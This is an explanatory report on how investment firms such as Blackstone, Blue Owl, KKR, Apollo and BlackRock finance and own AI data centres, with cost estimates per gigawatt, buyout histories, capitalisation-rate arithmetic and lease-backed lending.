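# Private equity financing of AI data centres and the concentration of computing capacity in a few investment firms

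## What an AI data centre consists of and who pays for it

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The industry measures a site's size by the electrical power it can use, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they need more capacity every year. Some of them own data centres, but they also rent, and much of the money for the rented sites comes through a small number of investment firms.

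The best-known investment firms financing AI data centres are Blackstone, Blue Owl, Brookfield, KKR, Apollo and BlackRock. They manage other people's money in private equity, property, infrastructure and credit funds, and use those funds to buy data-centre companies, pay for new buildings and lend against chips. Compute means installed chips together with the buildings and power they need to work. Whether a few financiers could come to control its supply depends heavily on which part of a site each firm holds, and on whether the firm owns that part or has only lent against it.

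### The layers of a site

Every large site starts with land and a connection to the electricity grid. A plot with permits and a finished high-voltage connection is harder to find than bare land. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists the connection and the permits among the scarce things a site developer brings to a deal. The site also needs power, either from a utility or from a plant on the site. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI assumes that a site draws 1.14 watts for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling is one of the main uses of the other 0.14 watts.

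The next layer is the building, which is called a powered shell when it has electricity and cooling but no chips. Someone then fills it with racks, which are cabinets of chips, and connects them with high-speed networks. An operator keeps the racks running, and an AI developer's models run on them.

One company can own nearly all of this. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, the largest of the hyperscalers (technology companies that run very large data centres for themselves and their cloud customers), build many sites that way. The layers can also have separate owners, as they do in Anthropic's current buildout. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the programme, project companies belonging to the developer TeraWulf own the buildings, and institutional investors have lent those companies $3.2 billion. Fluidstack, a neocloud (a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips),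 leases the buildings for ten years and supplies the capacity to Anthropic along with operating services. According to Epoch AI, the racks belong to another company, which exists only for this transaction. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, borrowing up to $34.5 billion from lenders led by funds that Apollo manages. Google has promised to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and the chip company Broadcom has made a similar promise for most of the chip debt.

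SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia secured 4.25 gigawatts at a SoftBank Energy campus for OpenAI's use.

Each role carries different powers. An owner collects the rent, gains or loses as the asset's value changes, and chooses the next tenant when a lease runs out. A lender receives scheduled interest and has little say while the payments arrive. It can claim the building or racks that serve as collateral only after a default. An operator runs the machines day to day under a contract. A tenant may use the capacity for as long as the lease lasts and it pays the rent. Headlines about Apollo "financing" a gigawatt of Anthropic's chips therefore refer to a loan. Apollo's funds cannot simply hand those chips to another developer, and if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease.

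### What one gigawatt costs

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, estimated in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion. He attributed $15 billion to $17 billion of that to land, power and the building shell, and the rest to computing, networking and storage equipment. At the midpoints of these ranges, land, power and the shell cost $16 billion and the equipment costs $39 billion, for a total of $55 billion.

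Unlike Huang, the brokerage Bernstein separated the power equipment from the building, in an estimate that Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Of a $35 billion total, generators and turbines accounted for about 6%, transformers 5%, and uninterruptible power supplies (which bridge an outage) 4%, or roughly $5 billion altogether. The cost of power equipment depends on a site's megawatts and hardly at all on the price of chips, so the dollar amount is a better guide to Huang's more expensive site than the percentage.

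| Part of a one-gigawatt site | Upfront cost | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Land, building and cooling | about $11 billion | 10 years or more |
| Power equipment | about $5 billion | 10 years or more |
| Chips, networking and storage | about $39 billion | 5–6 years in company accounts; 3–4 according to sceptics |
| Total | about $55 billion | |

The lifetimes come from FactSet (2026), a financial data company, which gives no upper limit for buildings. Nvidia's finance chief said the SoftBank Energy campus could house several generations of chips over 20 years.

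Huang sells the most expensive part of the site, so the figure is worth checking against others. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimates $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, account for $32 billion of that, leaving about $15 billion for everything else. Bernstein's total, for an older generation of chips, also implies about $15 billion of physical infrastructure. The estimates are therefore close for the site and the building but differ for the chips, whose price has been climbing. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia's revenue from each gigawatt rose from about $18 billion with its Hopper chips to $25 billion with Grace Blackwell and about $40 billion with Vera Rubin.

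Chips account for an even larger share of annual costs than of upfront costs, because they wear out or become outdated sooner. Epoch AI calculates that, to recover the outlay with a normal return over an asset's life, an owner must earn back 24% of the price each year for servers and networking and 13% for the facility. On the $55 billion site, this means about $9.4 billion a year for servers and networking and $2.1 billion for the facility. Electricity adds $1.3 billion a year on Foxconn's estimate, or about $0.6 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, and both figures are small compared with the annual cost of the chips.

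Chip life is therefore the assumption that matters most. Epoch AI's model site, which uses the older Grace Blackwell systems, costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Investors such as Michael Burry have argued that the equipment's useful life is closer to the shorter figure. FactSet finds that the market so far supports longer depreciation schedules, because rents and second-hand prices have held up for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago, though it attributes this partly to the current scarcity. Rents and prices might not hold up as well in a glut.

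These lifetimes help explain why different kinds of investors finance different layers. A building with a ten-year lease suits an infrastructure fund, which buys long-lived assets with contracted income. Chips suit lenders who expect repayment in about five years, and loans secured on chips now form a separate market.

### Whose money it is

The simplest way to pay for a data centre is with a company's own cash, which is largely what hyperscalers did until recently. The next simplest is a public bond, a loan in tradable pieces that any large investor can buy. Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It made up about 31% of all investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than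 6% in 2023. Banks also lend, and the largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a broad set of borrowers that includes big technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities.

Investment firms supply equity and private credit. With equity, a fund buys all or part of an asset and takes the profit or loss. Private equity funds typically buy whole companies and aim to sell them within several years, while infrastructure funds hold assets such as power plants and data centres for their income. Private credit consists of loans that funds and insurers make directly, outside the banks and the public bond market. The Federal Reserve found that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and other private lending vehicles held the riskier slices of data-centre debt.

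Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026) reports that infrastructure funds raised a record $221 billion in 2025, most of which went to experienced managers. In September 2025 these funds had just over $1.7 trillion in assets, including almost $400 billion not yet invested. Private property funds had another $2.1 trillion, of which $600 billion was uninvested. Goldman Sachs thinks infrastructure funds could pass $3 trillion by 2030. Together, the uninvested sums would cover little more than one year of hyperscaler spending at the 2026 rate, and the same funds also buy pipelines, warehouses and flats. Equity from funds alone could not pay for the buildout, so borrowing plays a large part in it.

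Little of this money belongs to the investment firms. In August 2026, Nvidia announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, with a target of more than $500 billion. *AI's future runs through credit desks* (Gul, 2026) points out that the capital was to come mainly from pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's surplus, often from oil) and household savings. Such institutions must make payments decades from now, and Goldman Sachs reports that they choose infrastructure for its steady income and protection against inflation, and to diversify their portfolios. Some invest alongside an investment firm, and others deal directly with a developer. CommercialSearch's *Who’s Funding the Data Center Boom?* names the Kuwait Investment Authority as a partner in Brookfield's AI programme and the Qatar Investment Authority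 as a partner of Blue Owl, while Canada's national pension investor has joined the property group Goodman to build data centres in Europe.

The firm that runs a fund earns money in two ways. It charges a management fee, usually between 1% and 2% of the fund each year, whether or not the investments do well. It also takes a share of the profit, known as carried interest, once the investors have received an agreed minimum return. This share is traditionally a fifth in private equity and often less in credit funds. If pension funds and insurers put $10 billion into a fund with a 1.5% fee, the firm collects $150 million a year. If the fund sells its data centres after five years for $6 billion more than it put in, and the investors have received their minimum return, a one-fifth share brings the firm $1.2 billion, though it may have supplied only a few per cent of the original money.

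Investors in such a fund normally have no vote on which sites to buy, whom to accept as a tenant or when to sell, because the fund's contract leaves those decisions to the firm. A few firms can therefore control a great deal of computing capacity that thousands of institutions have paid for. The fee also gives a firm a reason to keep raising larger funds, and data centres can absorb very large sums.

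### Why rich companies want outside money

A developer like Anthropic clearly needs outside financing. It announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. It is less obvious why the hyperscalers would need outside financing, since they are among the most profitable companies in history.

Their spending has outgrown even their income. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 spending plans of five companies at as much as $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Goldman Sachs expects the large technology companies leading the buildout to spend $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030, up from the $4.5 trillion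 it forecast before they reported their first-quarter results in 2026.

Epoch AI compared this kind of spending with the cash that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generate from their businesses. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital spending grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. On those trends, free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, would reach zero for the group around the third quarter of 2026, for Alphabet early in 2027 and for Meta later that year. Alphabet and Meta both reached that point sooner. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft. Amazon took in $42.4 billion from operations that quarter and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026).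 The quarterly figures slightly overstate Amazon's shortfall, because the company collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

None of this means the hyperscalers are in financial distress. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). According to FactSet, four of the five hyperscalers it follows have total debt of about one year's operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) or less. They could borrow more, and they are doing so. New debt covered 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026.

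Technology companies that borrow are limited first by how much of their debt bond buyers will hold. Many funds cap their holdings of any one company's debt, and a few technology companies now account for a large share of all new corporate bonds. Goldman Sachs expects these caps to restrict borrowing more in coming years, though it says their size is "still heavily debated". Credit ratings are another limit. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, citing its spending, its negative cash flow and its dependence on a few customers. If the rating fell one more step, investors who may hold only investment-grade debt could not buy Oracle's bonds. Companies can avoid debt by selling shares, but this dilutes existing owners. Alphabet sold shares in June 2026 in an offering of $84.75 billion, of which a little over half was for general purposes such as AI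 spending.

Market sentiment also affects financing. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, as lenders grew warier of neoclouds, Oracle and SoftBank. Yet Moltzen calculates that four companies raised $50 billion and a further €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November.

Leasing avoids most of these limits. An outside owner finances and builds the data centre, and the hyperscaler pays rent over many years. The commitment does not appear as a liability on the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the lease begins. FactSet counted about $820 billion of such lease-related commitments at its five hyperscalers in July 2026. The Federal Reserve found more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started at seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. It found over $2 trillion more in residual value guarantees,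 which are promises to make up a shortfall if an asset loses too much value, and in contracts that oblige a company to pay whether or not it takes delivery. It cautions that these totals are not directly comparable with debt, because they add up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones. Data-centre developers then borrow the cost of construction against the leases, according to Lichtenberg.

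## How investment funds came to own data-centre companies

Until 2021, several of the largest companies that build data centres and rent them to hyperscalers traded on the stock market. Investment firms have since bought many of these companies, sold some to one another and founded new ones.

### What counts as control

A firm controls a data-centre company when it can choose the people who run it, and through them decide where to build, which tenants to accept, how much to borrow and when to sell. Holding more than half of the votes usually brings that power, though a contract between the owners can limit it. In November 2026, for example, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a listed trust that Blackstone manages, agreed to take 75.1% of two companies that will own 13 Amazon data centres, with Amazon keeping the other 24.9%. The trust will manage both companies but will need Amazon's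 approval for certain major decisions, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator.

An investor with a minority stake shares in the profits and may have a board seat or a veto, but it cannot direct the company alone. Stonepeak, an infrastructure investor, holds a minority stake in the data-centre operator CoreSite, and the listed company American Tower owns the majority.

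A joint venture gives an investor a say over only the sites in the venture. Blackstone had one with Digital Realty, a listed company with more than 300 facilities. Blackstone's funds owned 80% of two data centres in Manassas, Virginia, and 50% of another in nearby Sterling, but did not control Digital Realty.

Using the word "own" loosely can inflate the number of data-centre companies attributed to private equity. *Private equity cash fuels data center buildout* (2026), by the campaign group Private Equity Stakeholder Project, states in a heading that private equity owns half of the largest American data-centre owners, and the table below it lists private equity owners for 12 of the 25 largest companies. The 12 include Digital Realty, counted because of the Blackstone venture, and CoreSite. Excluding those two leaves ten, and control of these is often shared. DataBank, for example, has seven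 institutional owners.

### The buyouts of 2021 and 2022

Blackstone bought the operator QTS in 2021. KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), an infrastructure investor, agreed to buy CyrusOne later that year, and in 2022 DigitalBridge and the Australian fund manager IFM Investors agreed to buy Switch. All three agreements came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The buyers were investing in the growth of cloud computing, and AI later added to the demand for data centres.

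The table lists these buyouts with the later deals. Prices for whole companies include their debts.

| Company | Who took control | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTS | Blackstone | at least $10 billion | bought 2021 |
| CyrusOne | KKR and GIP | $15 billion | agreed 2021, completed 2022 |
| Switch | DigitalBridge and IFM Investors | $11 billion | agreed and completed 2022 |
| AirTrunk | Blackstone, with Canada's national pension investor | about $16 billion | bought 2024 |
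| Aligned | AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX and BlackRock's GIP | about $40 billion | agreed October 2025, completed 21 July 2026 |
| DigitalBridge (a fund manager) | SoftBank | $3.1 billion for the shares, about $4 billion with debt | agreed December 2025, completed 30 September 2026 |
| Helix | new company from KKR and partners | more than $10 billion committed | launched June 2026 |

The prices for the first three come from a June 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Blackstone's chief executive (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren adds that most of the 451 private equity deals for data-centre businesses between 2022 and 2024 were leveraged buyouts. In a leveraged buyout, the fund borrows much of the price, and the acquired company owes the debt. A firm can therefore take control of a $10 billion company with far less than $10 billion from its investors.

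### Why listed trusts were poorly placed to build

QTS and CyrusOne were real estate investment trusts, and Switch was planning to become one. Such a trust pays little or no corporate income tax in the United States as long as it distributes at least 90% of its taxable income to shareholders each year. The rule suits a company that collects rent on finished buildings, but it limits how much profit a growing company can keep to build new ones.

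A trust that takes in $300 million a year in cash from its buildings and deducts $100 million of depreciation has a taxable income of $200 million. It must pay out $180 million, which leaves $120 million in cash. A new 100-megawatt data centre at $15 million a megawatt costs $1.5 billion, more than 12 years of that retained cash, so the trust has to borrow or sell new shares. Selling shares immediately reduces income per share, while the new building may not open and earn rent for two or three years. Shareholders who bought the trust for its dividend tend to dislike that.

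A private fund can wait longer for returns than a listed trust can. Its investors commit money for years, provide it when the firm calls for it, and do not expect a dividend every quarter, so a data-centre company the fund owns can put all its rent into construction. According to Bisnow's *Blackstone Targets $1.75B IPO For Data Center REIT*, QTS has increased its leased megawatts fourteenfold since the buyout, and Blackstone expects it to become the most profitable investment in the firm's history. Nobody can know how much QTS would have grown as a listed trust in the same boom, but growth on that scale would have required repeated share sales.

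Despite the handicap of the payout rule, two listed trusts, Equinix and Digital Realty, are among the six largest American operators in the campaign group's table. Digital Realty partly avoided the problem by bringing in Blackstone's funds in 2023 to share the cost of the three Virginia buildings. The funds carried most of the cost while the buildings earned no rent. In June 2026, with all three leased, Digital Realty agreed to buy Blackstone out. Its finance chief expects the purchase to raise earnings per share in 2027 and 2028, as construction ends and rents begin.

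### Build, lease and sell

The profit in such a deal depends on two percentages. The yield on cost is a building's yearly income, after running costs, as a share of what it cost to build. The capitalisation rate is the first year's income as a share of the price a buyer pays, as Dina (2026), in *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres*, explains. Since the income is the same in both, two short formulas follow:

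- sale price = yearly income ÷ capitalisation rate
- profit = building cost × (yield on cost ÷ capitalisation rate − 1)

Suppose a fund spends $1 billion, including interest during construction, on a building that will bring in $90 million a year, a 9% yield on cost. Lenders supply $600 million and the fund's investors $400 million. If a buyer accepts a capitalisation rate of 6.5%, close to the rate in the Virginia sale, the building sells for $1,385 million. After repaying the lenders, the fund has $785 million left, nearly double what its investors put in.

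The rent has not changed, so the $385 million profit comes entirely from the gap between the builder's 9% yield and the buyer's 6.5%. The builder risks a late grid connection, cost overruns or failure to find a tenant. A buyer of the finished building faces little of this risk and has a hyperscaler's rent under contract for a decade or more, so it will accept a lower yield. Much of the gain arises when a creditworthy tenant signs the lease, often well before the building is complete.

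The fund can also keep the building and refinance it. A new loan for 65% of the building's value would raise about $900 million, enough to repay the $600 million construction loan and return $300 million of the investors' $400 million.

Higher interest rates work against both routes. Buyers compare a leased building with bonds and borrow much of the price, so they usually demand a higher capitalisation rate when interest rates rise. The table shows the effect on a building whose rent stays the same.

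| Capitalisation rate | Value of the building | Profit | Gain on investors' $400 million | Cash from refinancing, after repaying the construction loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $1,385 million | $385 million | 96% | $300 million |
| 7.5% | $1,200 million | $200 million | 50% | $180 million |
| 9% | $1,000 million | nil | nil | $50 million |
| 10% | $900 million | −$100 million | −25% | −$15 million |

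A rise of one percentage point, from 6.5% to 7.5%, reduces the building's value by 13% and the profit by almost half. Higher interest on construction loans matters much less. If the fund draws its $600 million evenly over two years, an extra percentage point of interest costs about $6 million, compared with the $185 million it loses on the sale price.

Capitalisation rates do not exactly follow interest rates, and higher rents can offset a rise in them. In the example, raising the rent from $90 million to $104 million would restore all the value lost at a 7.5% capitalisation rate. Scarcity has probably given landlords some of this protection in recent years. CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom* reports that American vacancies are at historic lows and that a shortage of power is the main constraint on building. Higher market rents would not help a fund that had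 agreed its rents before rates rose.

The Virginia sale allows a rough check against a real case. Digital Realty valued the three buildings, which total 288 megawatts, at $7.8 billion, including debt and the cost of finishing them. At a capitalisation rate of 6.5%, this implies yearly income of about $507 million. The partners did not publish what the buildings cost. At $15 million a megawatt, in line with Foxconn's and Bernstein's estimates for everything except the computing equipment, they would have cost $4.3 billion, for a gain of $3.5 billion. At $20 million a megawatt, the gain would be $2 billion. Blackstone's funds held 64% of the equity overall, so their share of the gain would be between about $1.3 billion and $2.2 billion.

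They have not yet turned all of it into cash. Digital Realty agreed to pay $3.5 billion, but $2.3 billion of that was in its own shares, whose price also depends on interest rates and demand for data centres.

### Sales from fund to fund

Funds eventually have to sell the companies they own, and in the largest deals so far they sold to other funds. Blackstone bought AirTrunk, the biggest data-centre company in the Asia-Pacific region, from a group led by the Australian asset manager Macquarie. The Real Deal's *Blackstone launches IPO for data center REIT* (2026) gives the price as $16 billion. Bisnow's figure of $24 billion is evidently the same price in Australian dollars.

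Macquarie also sold Aligned. When its funds took over in 2018, Aligned had two working facilities with 85 megawatts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). By the sale in July 2026, it had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, including sites still in planning (Aligned Data Centers, 2026). The campaign group's table shows Aligned with 548 megawatts in operation in the United States in 2025. Much of the $40 billion must therefore have paid for land, power connections and the prospect of future leases.

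Three investors bought Aligned: GIP, which had belonged to BlackRock since 2024; MGX, a technology investor based in Abu Dhabi; and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a joint investment vehicle that GIP and MGX helped to set up. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025) lists BlackRock, GIP, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia as the partnership's founders. Aligned was the partnership's first investment. The partnership aims to raise $30 billion of equity, which could support $100 billion of investment once it adds debt. The three buyers own all of Aligned's equity and have committed another $5 billion for expansion, while the existing managers continue to run the company. The group that controls Aligned includes members with different interests, such as Microsoft, which rents data centres, and Nvidia, which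 sells the chips that go into them.

Control can also change hands when somebody buys the firm that manages the funds. BlackRock acquired its interest in CyrusOne this way when it bought GIP for $12.5 billion in 2024. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group and one of OpenAI's main backers, also bought a fund manager, DigitalBridge. It offered $16 a share, which valued the firm at about $4 billion including debt (SoftBank Group, 2025). Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* gives 30 September 2026 as the completion date and describes DigitalBridge as a controlled subsidiary.

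DigitalBridge manages about $108 billion of assets (Baldock 2026, *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*), some 35 times what SoftBank paid for its shares. SoftBank bought the manager, not the assets, but the manager votes the large stakes that its funds hold in Switch, Vantage and DataBank. DigitalBridge's chief executive, Marc Ganzi, told the Financial Times that SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, wants control over three layers of AI: models through the stake in OpenAI, chips through the designer Arm, and power and data centres through DigitalBridge. Ganzi also said that the firm would remain independent and raise money from outside institutions, with SoftBank as the lead investor in its future funds. Son's aim and the firm's independence could conflict if OpenAI and a better-paying tenant wanted the same building, because DigitalBridge would owe its fund investors the higher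 rent.

KKR founded a company instead of buying one, launching Helix Digital Infrastructure in June 2026 with the Kuwait Investment Authority, Nvidia and the Texan power company Vistra. According to the announcement, which I-Connect007 carried, the partners and other investors have promised to supply more than $10 billion as Helix needs it. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, leads the company. The Real Deal's *Billions flow across data center deals despite headwinds* (2026) describes a plan for hyperscalers to get data centres, electricity and network connections from a single supplier. Vistra is the preferred source of power, and Nvidia will help to install its chips. Helix started without a portfolio of working sites like those of QTS or Aligned.

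### The return to the stock market

The portfolios have become harder to sell as they have grown. Sales of North American data centres fell by more than half in the first six months of 2025, even though construction was booming, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Bisnow. Developers needed buyers with permanent capital, and Blackstone set out to create one.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust raised $1.75 billion in May 2026 by selling 87.5 million shares at $20 each. It is a real estate investment trust, the legal form that had hampered QTS and CyrusOne, but it looks for new buildings that hyperscalers have already leased and leaves the risks of construction and of finding a tenant to others. CRE Daily's *Data Center REIT IPO Launches With Blackstone* reports that it does not intend to buy land or build at first. A company that collects rent from the day it buys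 a building can pay out most of its income without much difficulty. The trust is in effect the buyer at 6.5% or 7% that the calculation above requires.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust owned nothing when it listed. A Blackstone affiliate manages it under contract (Nicholson, *Blackstone Raises $1.75B in BXDC IPO*). Blackstone had said it might buy $200 million of the shares, or 11% of the offering (Renaissance Capital, *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust prices $1.75 billion IPO*, 2026). Most of the money therefore came from other investors, while Blackstone's managers choose the buildings, as in the firm's private funds.

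New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights* reports that the trust's prospectus identified about $25 billion of possible purchases, at an assumed average of $15 million a megawatt. The trust's first deal was with a hyperscaler, Amazon, rather than a developer. Amazon will put 13 new powered shells in Indiana and Mississippi, totalling 647 megawatts, into the two joint companies and rent them all back. The $5 billion price is about $7.7 million a megawatt, roughly half the prospectus figure, probably in large part because Amazon fits out the buildings itself.

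The trust expects to pay with $1.9 billion from its share sale and about $2.5 billion in mortgages, while Amazon's remaining stake accounts for the other $0.6 billion. Either side may withdraw if the deal has not closed by 31 December 2026, and a side that fails to complete it when required must pay the other $150 million.

At the agreed capitalisation rate of 7%, the buildings bring in $350 million in the first year. If we assume, for illustration, that the mortgages cost 6%, interest is $150 million and the owners keep $200 million, an 8% return on their $2.5 billion. If the mortgages cost 8%, the return drops to 6%, less than the 7% the owners would earn with no debt. High interest rates can therefore deter the trust from buying, and can also deter developers who count on selling to such buyers.

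### How much of the investment is private equity

Private equity investment in American data centres rose from $13.79 billion in 2024 to $45.70 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026). The 2025 figure was 72% of a total of $63.35 billion.

The jump comes from one transaction, the purchase of Aligned, which S&P counted in 2025, when the buyers had agreed to it but not yet paid. If S&P counted the full $40 billion, private equity's other investments that year came to $5.7 billion, which is 24% of the remaining $23.35 billion total and less than half of what private equity invested in 2024. The purchase price went to Macquarie's funds and their partners for an existing company, and only the further $5 billion is for new capacity.

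The total leaves out most spending on data centres. S&P Global (2025) describes its data as covering mergers and acquisitions, sales of assets and equity investments. The data therefore exclude sites that hyperscalers build with their own cash, and most of what QTS spends on new buildings now that Blackstone owns it. CommercialSearch cites a Reuters figure of nearly $500 billion for all data-centre investment in 2025, apparently worldwide, and private equity's $45.7 billion is about 9% of that. The "over 70% of investments into the country's data centers" in Warren's letter is private equity's share of the deals S&P counted, not of all investment.

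S&P's categories also leave out the investment firms' lending. A loan from a private credit fund to build a data centre or buy its chips is not counted in the 72%, even when the same firm has another fund that buys data-centre companies.

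## How a long lease is turned into a loan

Investment firms usually find a tenant for a data centre before they build it. Lenders are willing to put up most of the cost because the tenant has promised to pay rent for a decade or more. How much they will lend depends mainly on the length of the lease and on how likely the tenant is to keep paying.

### From signature to refinancing

A developer secures land and a power connection, then signs a lease with a tenant before construction begins. It puts the site and the lease into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that owns one project and borrows against it, to keep the project's debts separate from those of its backers. If the project fails, lenders can take the building and the rent, but they normally have no claim on the investment firm's other assets.

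The vehicle takes out a construction loan and draws it in stages as work proceeds. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advised the investment firm Ares, describes a $2.4 billion facility for the developer Vantage. Ares's funds committed about $1.6 billion of it but paid out only about $330 million on the first day. Part of the facility replaced older debt and part was for new construction.

Lenders also want rights over the lease, because a building without its tenant is worth much less to them. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a note on AI financing by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, lists what they need: control of the account that receives the revenue, a claim on the main contracts, and the right to correct a borrower's default or step in and replace the operator. With those rights, a lender can keep the site running and the rent coming in after the owner fails.

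Once the building is finished and the tenant accepts it, rent begins and the construction risk ends. The owner can then replace the construction loan with longer-term debt, often bonds sold privately to insurers and investment funds, and use the rent to make the debt payments. Any money left over can go into the next building. Stack, Blue Owl's data-centre company, raised $2.1 billion in February 2026 and was seeking another $5.9 billion by July, according to *Blue Owl’s Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* (Stanciuc, 2026).

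Even a well-known owner can struggle to sell such debt. In October 2026, Blackstone's QTS tried to raise about $800 million through a special-purpose vehicle, with notes lasting 7 to 15 years. Some investors thought the interest rate was too low, and others had limited room for more QTS debt because the company had already borrowed in the same market several times. Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Blackstone preferred a smaller deal to a higher rate. QTS settled for $300 million: $100 million of seven-year notes at 2.45 percentage points above the benchmark rate and a $200 million bank loan.

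*With Data Centers, Lenders Are Getting a Lot More Selective* (Coen, 2026) attributes some of the new caution to local opposition and to doubts about whether data centres should count as a separate class of property. QTS could manage without the other $500 million, but a developer whose construction loan is about to expire has less choice, and many loans come due between 2027 and 2029.

### How much a lender will advance

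Lenders often set the size of a loan with the debt service coverage ratio, which compares a building's income with the payments on its debt:

- coverage ratio = yearly income after running costs ÷ yearly payments of interest and principal

At a ratio of 1.25, income could fall by a fifth before the owner missed a payment. For a loan that the owner repays in equal yearly instalments, the ratio gives a maximum size:

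- largest loan = (yearly income ÷ coverage ratio) × (1 − (1 + interest rate)^−years) ÷ interest rate

The $1 billion building in the earlier example earns $90 million a year. A lender that requires income to be at least 1.25 times loan payments will allow payments of up to $72 million a year. *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) puts the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.29% on 30 September 2026. Adding the 2.45 percentage points that QTS paid gives an interest rate of about 7.75%.

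| How the owner repays | Largest loan on $90 million of yearly income |
|---|---|
| In full over 20 years | $720 million |
| In full over 15 years | $626 million |
| In full over 10 years | $489 million |
| In full over 4 years | $240 million |
| Interest only, with the principal due at the end | $929 million |

A 15-year lease can therefore support a loan slightly larger than the $600 million construction loan in the example, so most of the investors' $400 million would stay in the building. To borrow $900 million and return most of the investors' money, as in the earlier refinancing example, the owner needs a loan that defers nearly all of the principal. The lender then depends on someone being willing to pay well for the building when the debt falls due.

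Rising interest rates during 2026 reduced these amounts. In early January, when the ten-year government yield was 4.19%, the 15-year loan would have been about $670 million with the same margin.

Higher interest rates can also hurt an owner years later if the loan comes due before the lease ends. Suppose the owner has to refinance the $929 million interest-only loan at 9.75% after seven years. Annual interest rises from $72 million to $91 million, more than the building's original income. If income had grown by 2% a year, it would have reached $103 million by then, about $12 million more than the interest. Digital Realty, by contrast, benefited from the market when it re-signed large leases at rents 66.7% higher, according to Global Data Center Hub. An owner can gain from higher market rents in this way only when its leases expire, so a long lease protects the lender from falling rents but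 keeps the owner from benefiting when they rise.

### What the landlords say about their leases

Three of the largest firms described their contracts to investors and reporters in October 2026, when the safety of AI lending was already in question. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) summarises Reuters' reporting.

| Firm | Length of lease | Other terms |
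|---|---|---|
| Ares | 12 to 15 years, signed before completion | investment-grade hyperscalers as tenants; rent linked to inflation; no termination rights |
| Blue Owl | generally 15 to 20 years | rent rises every year |
| Blackstone | 15 to 20 years initially, for most of the portfolio | 96% of counterparties investment grade, with an average market value of $2.5 trillion |

These terms suit this kind of borrowing because leases of 15 to 20 years outlast most loans, and annual rent increases give some protection when the owner has to refinance. A year earlier, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, gave Commercial Observer the same range of lease lengths and said that tenants had market values of roughly $1 trillion to $4 trillion.

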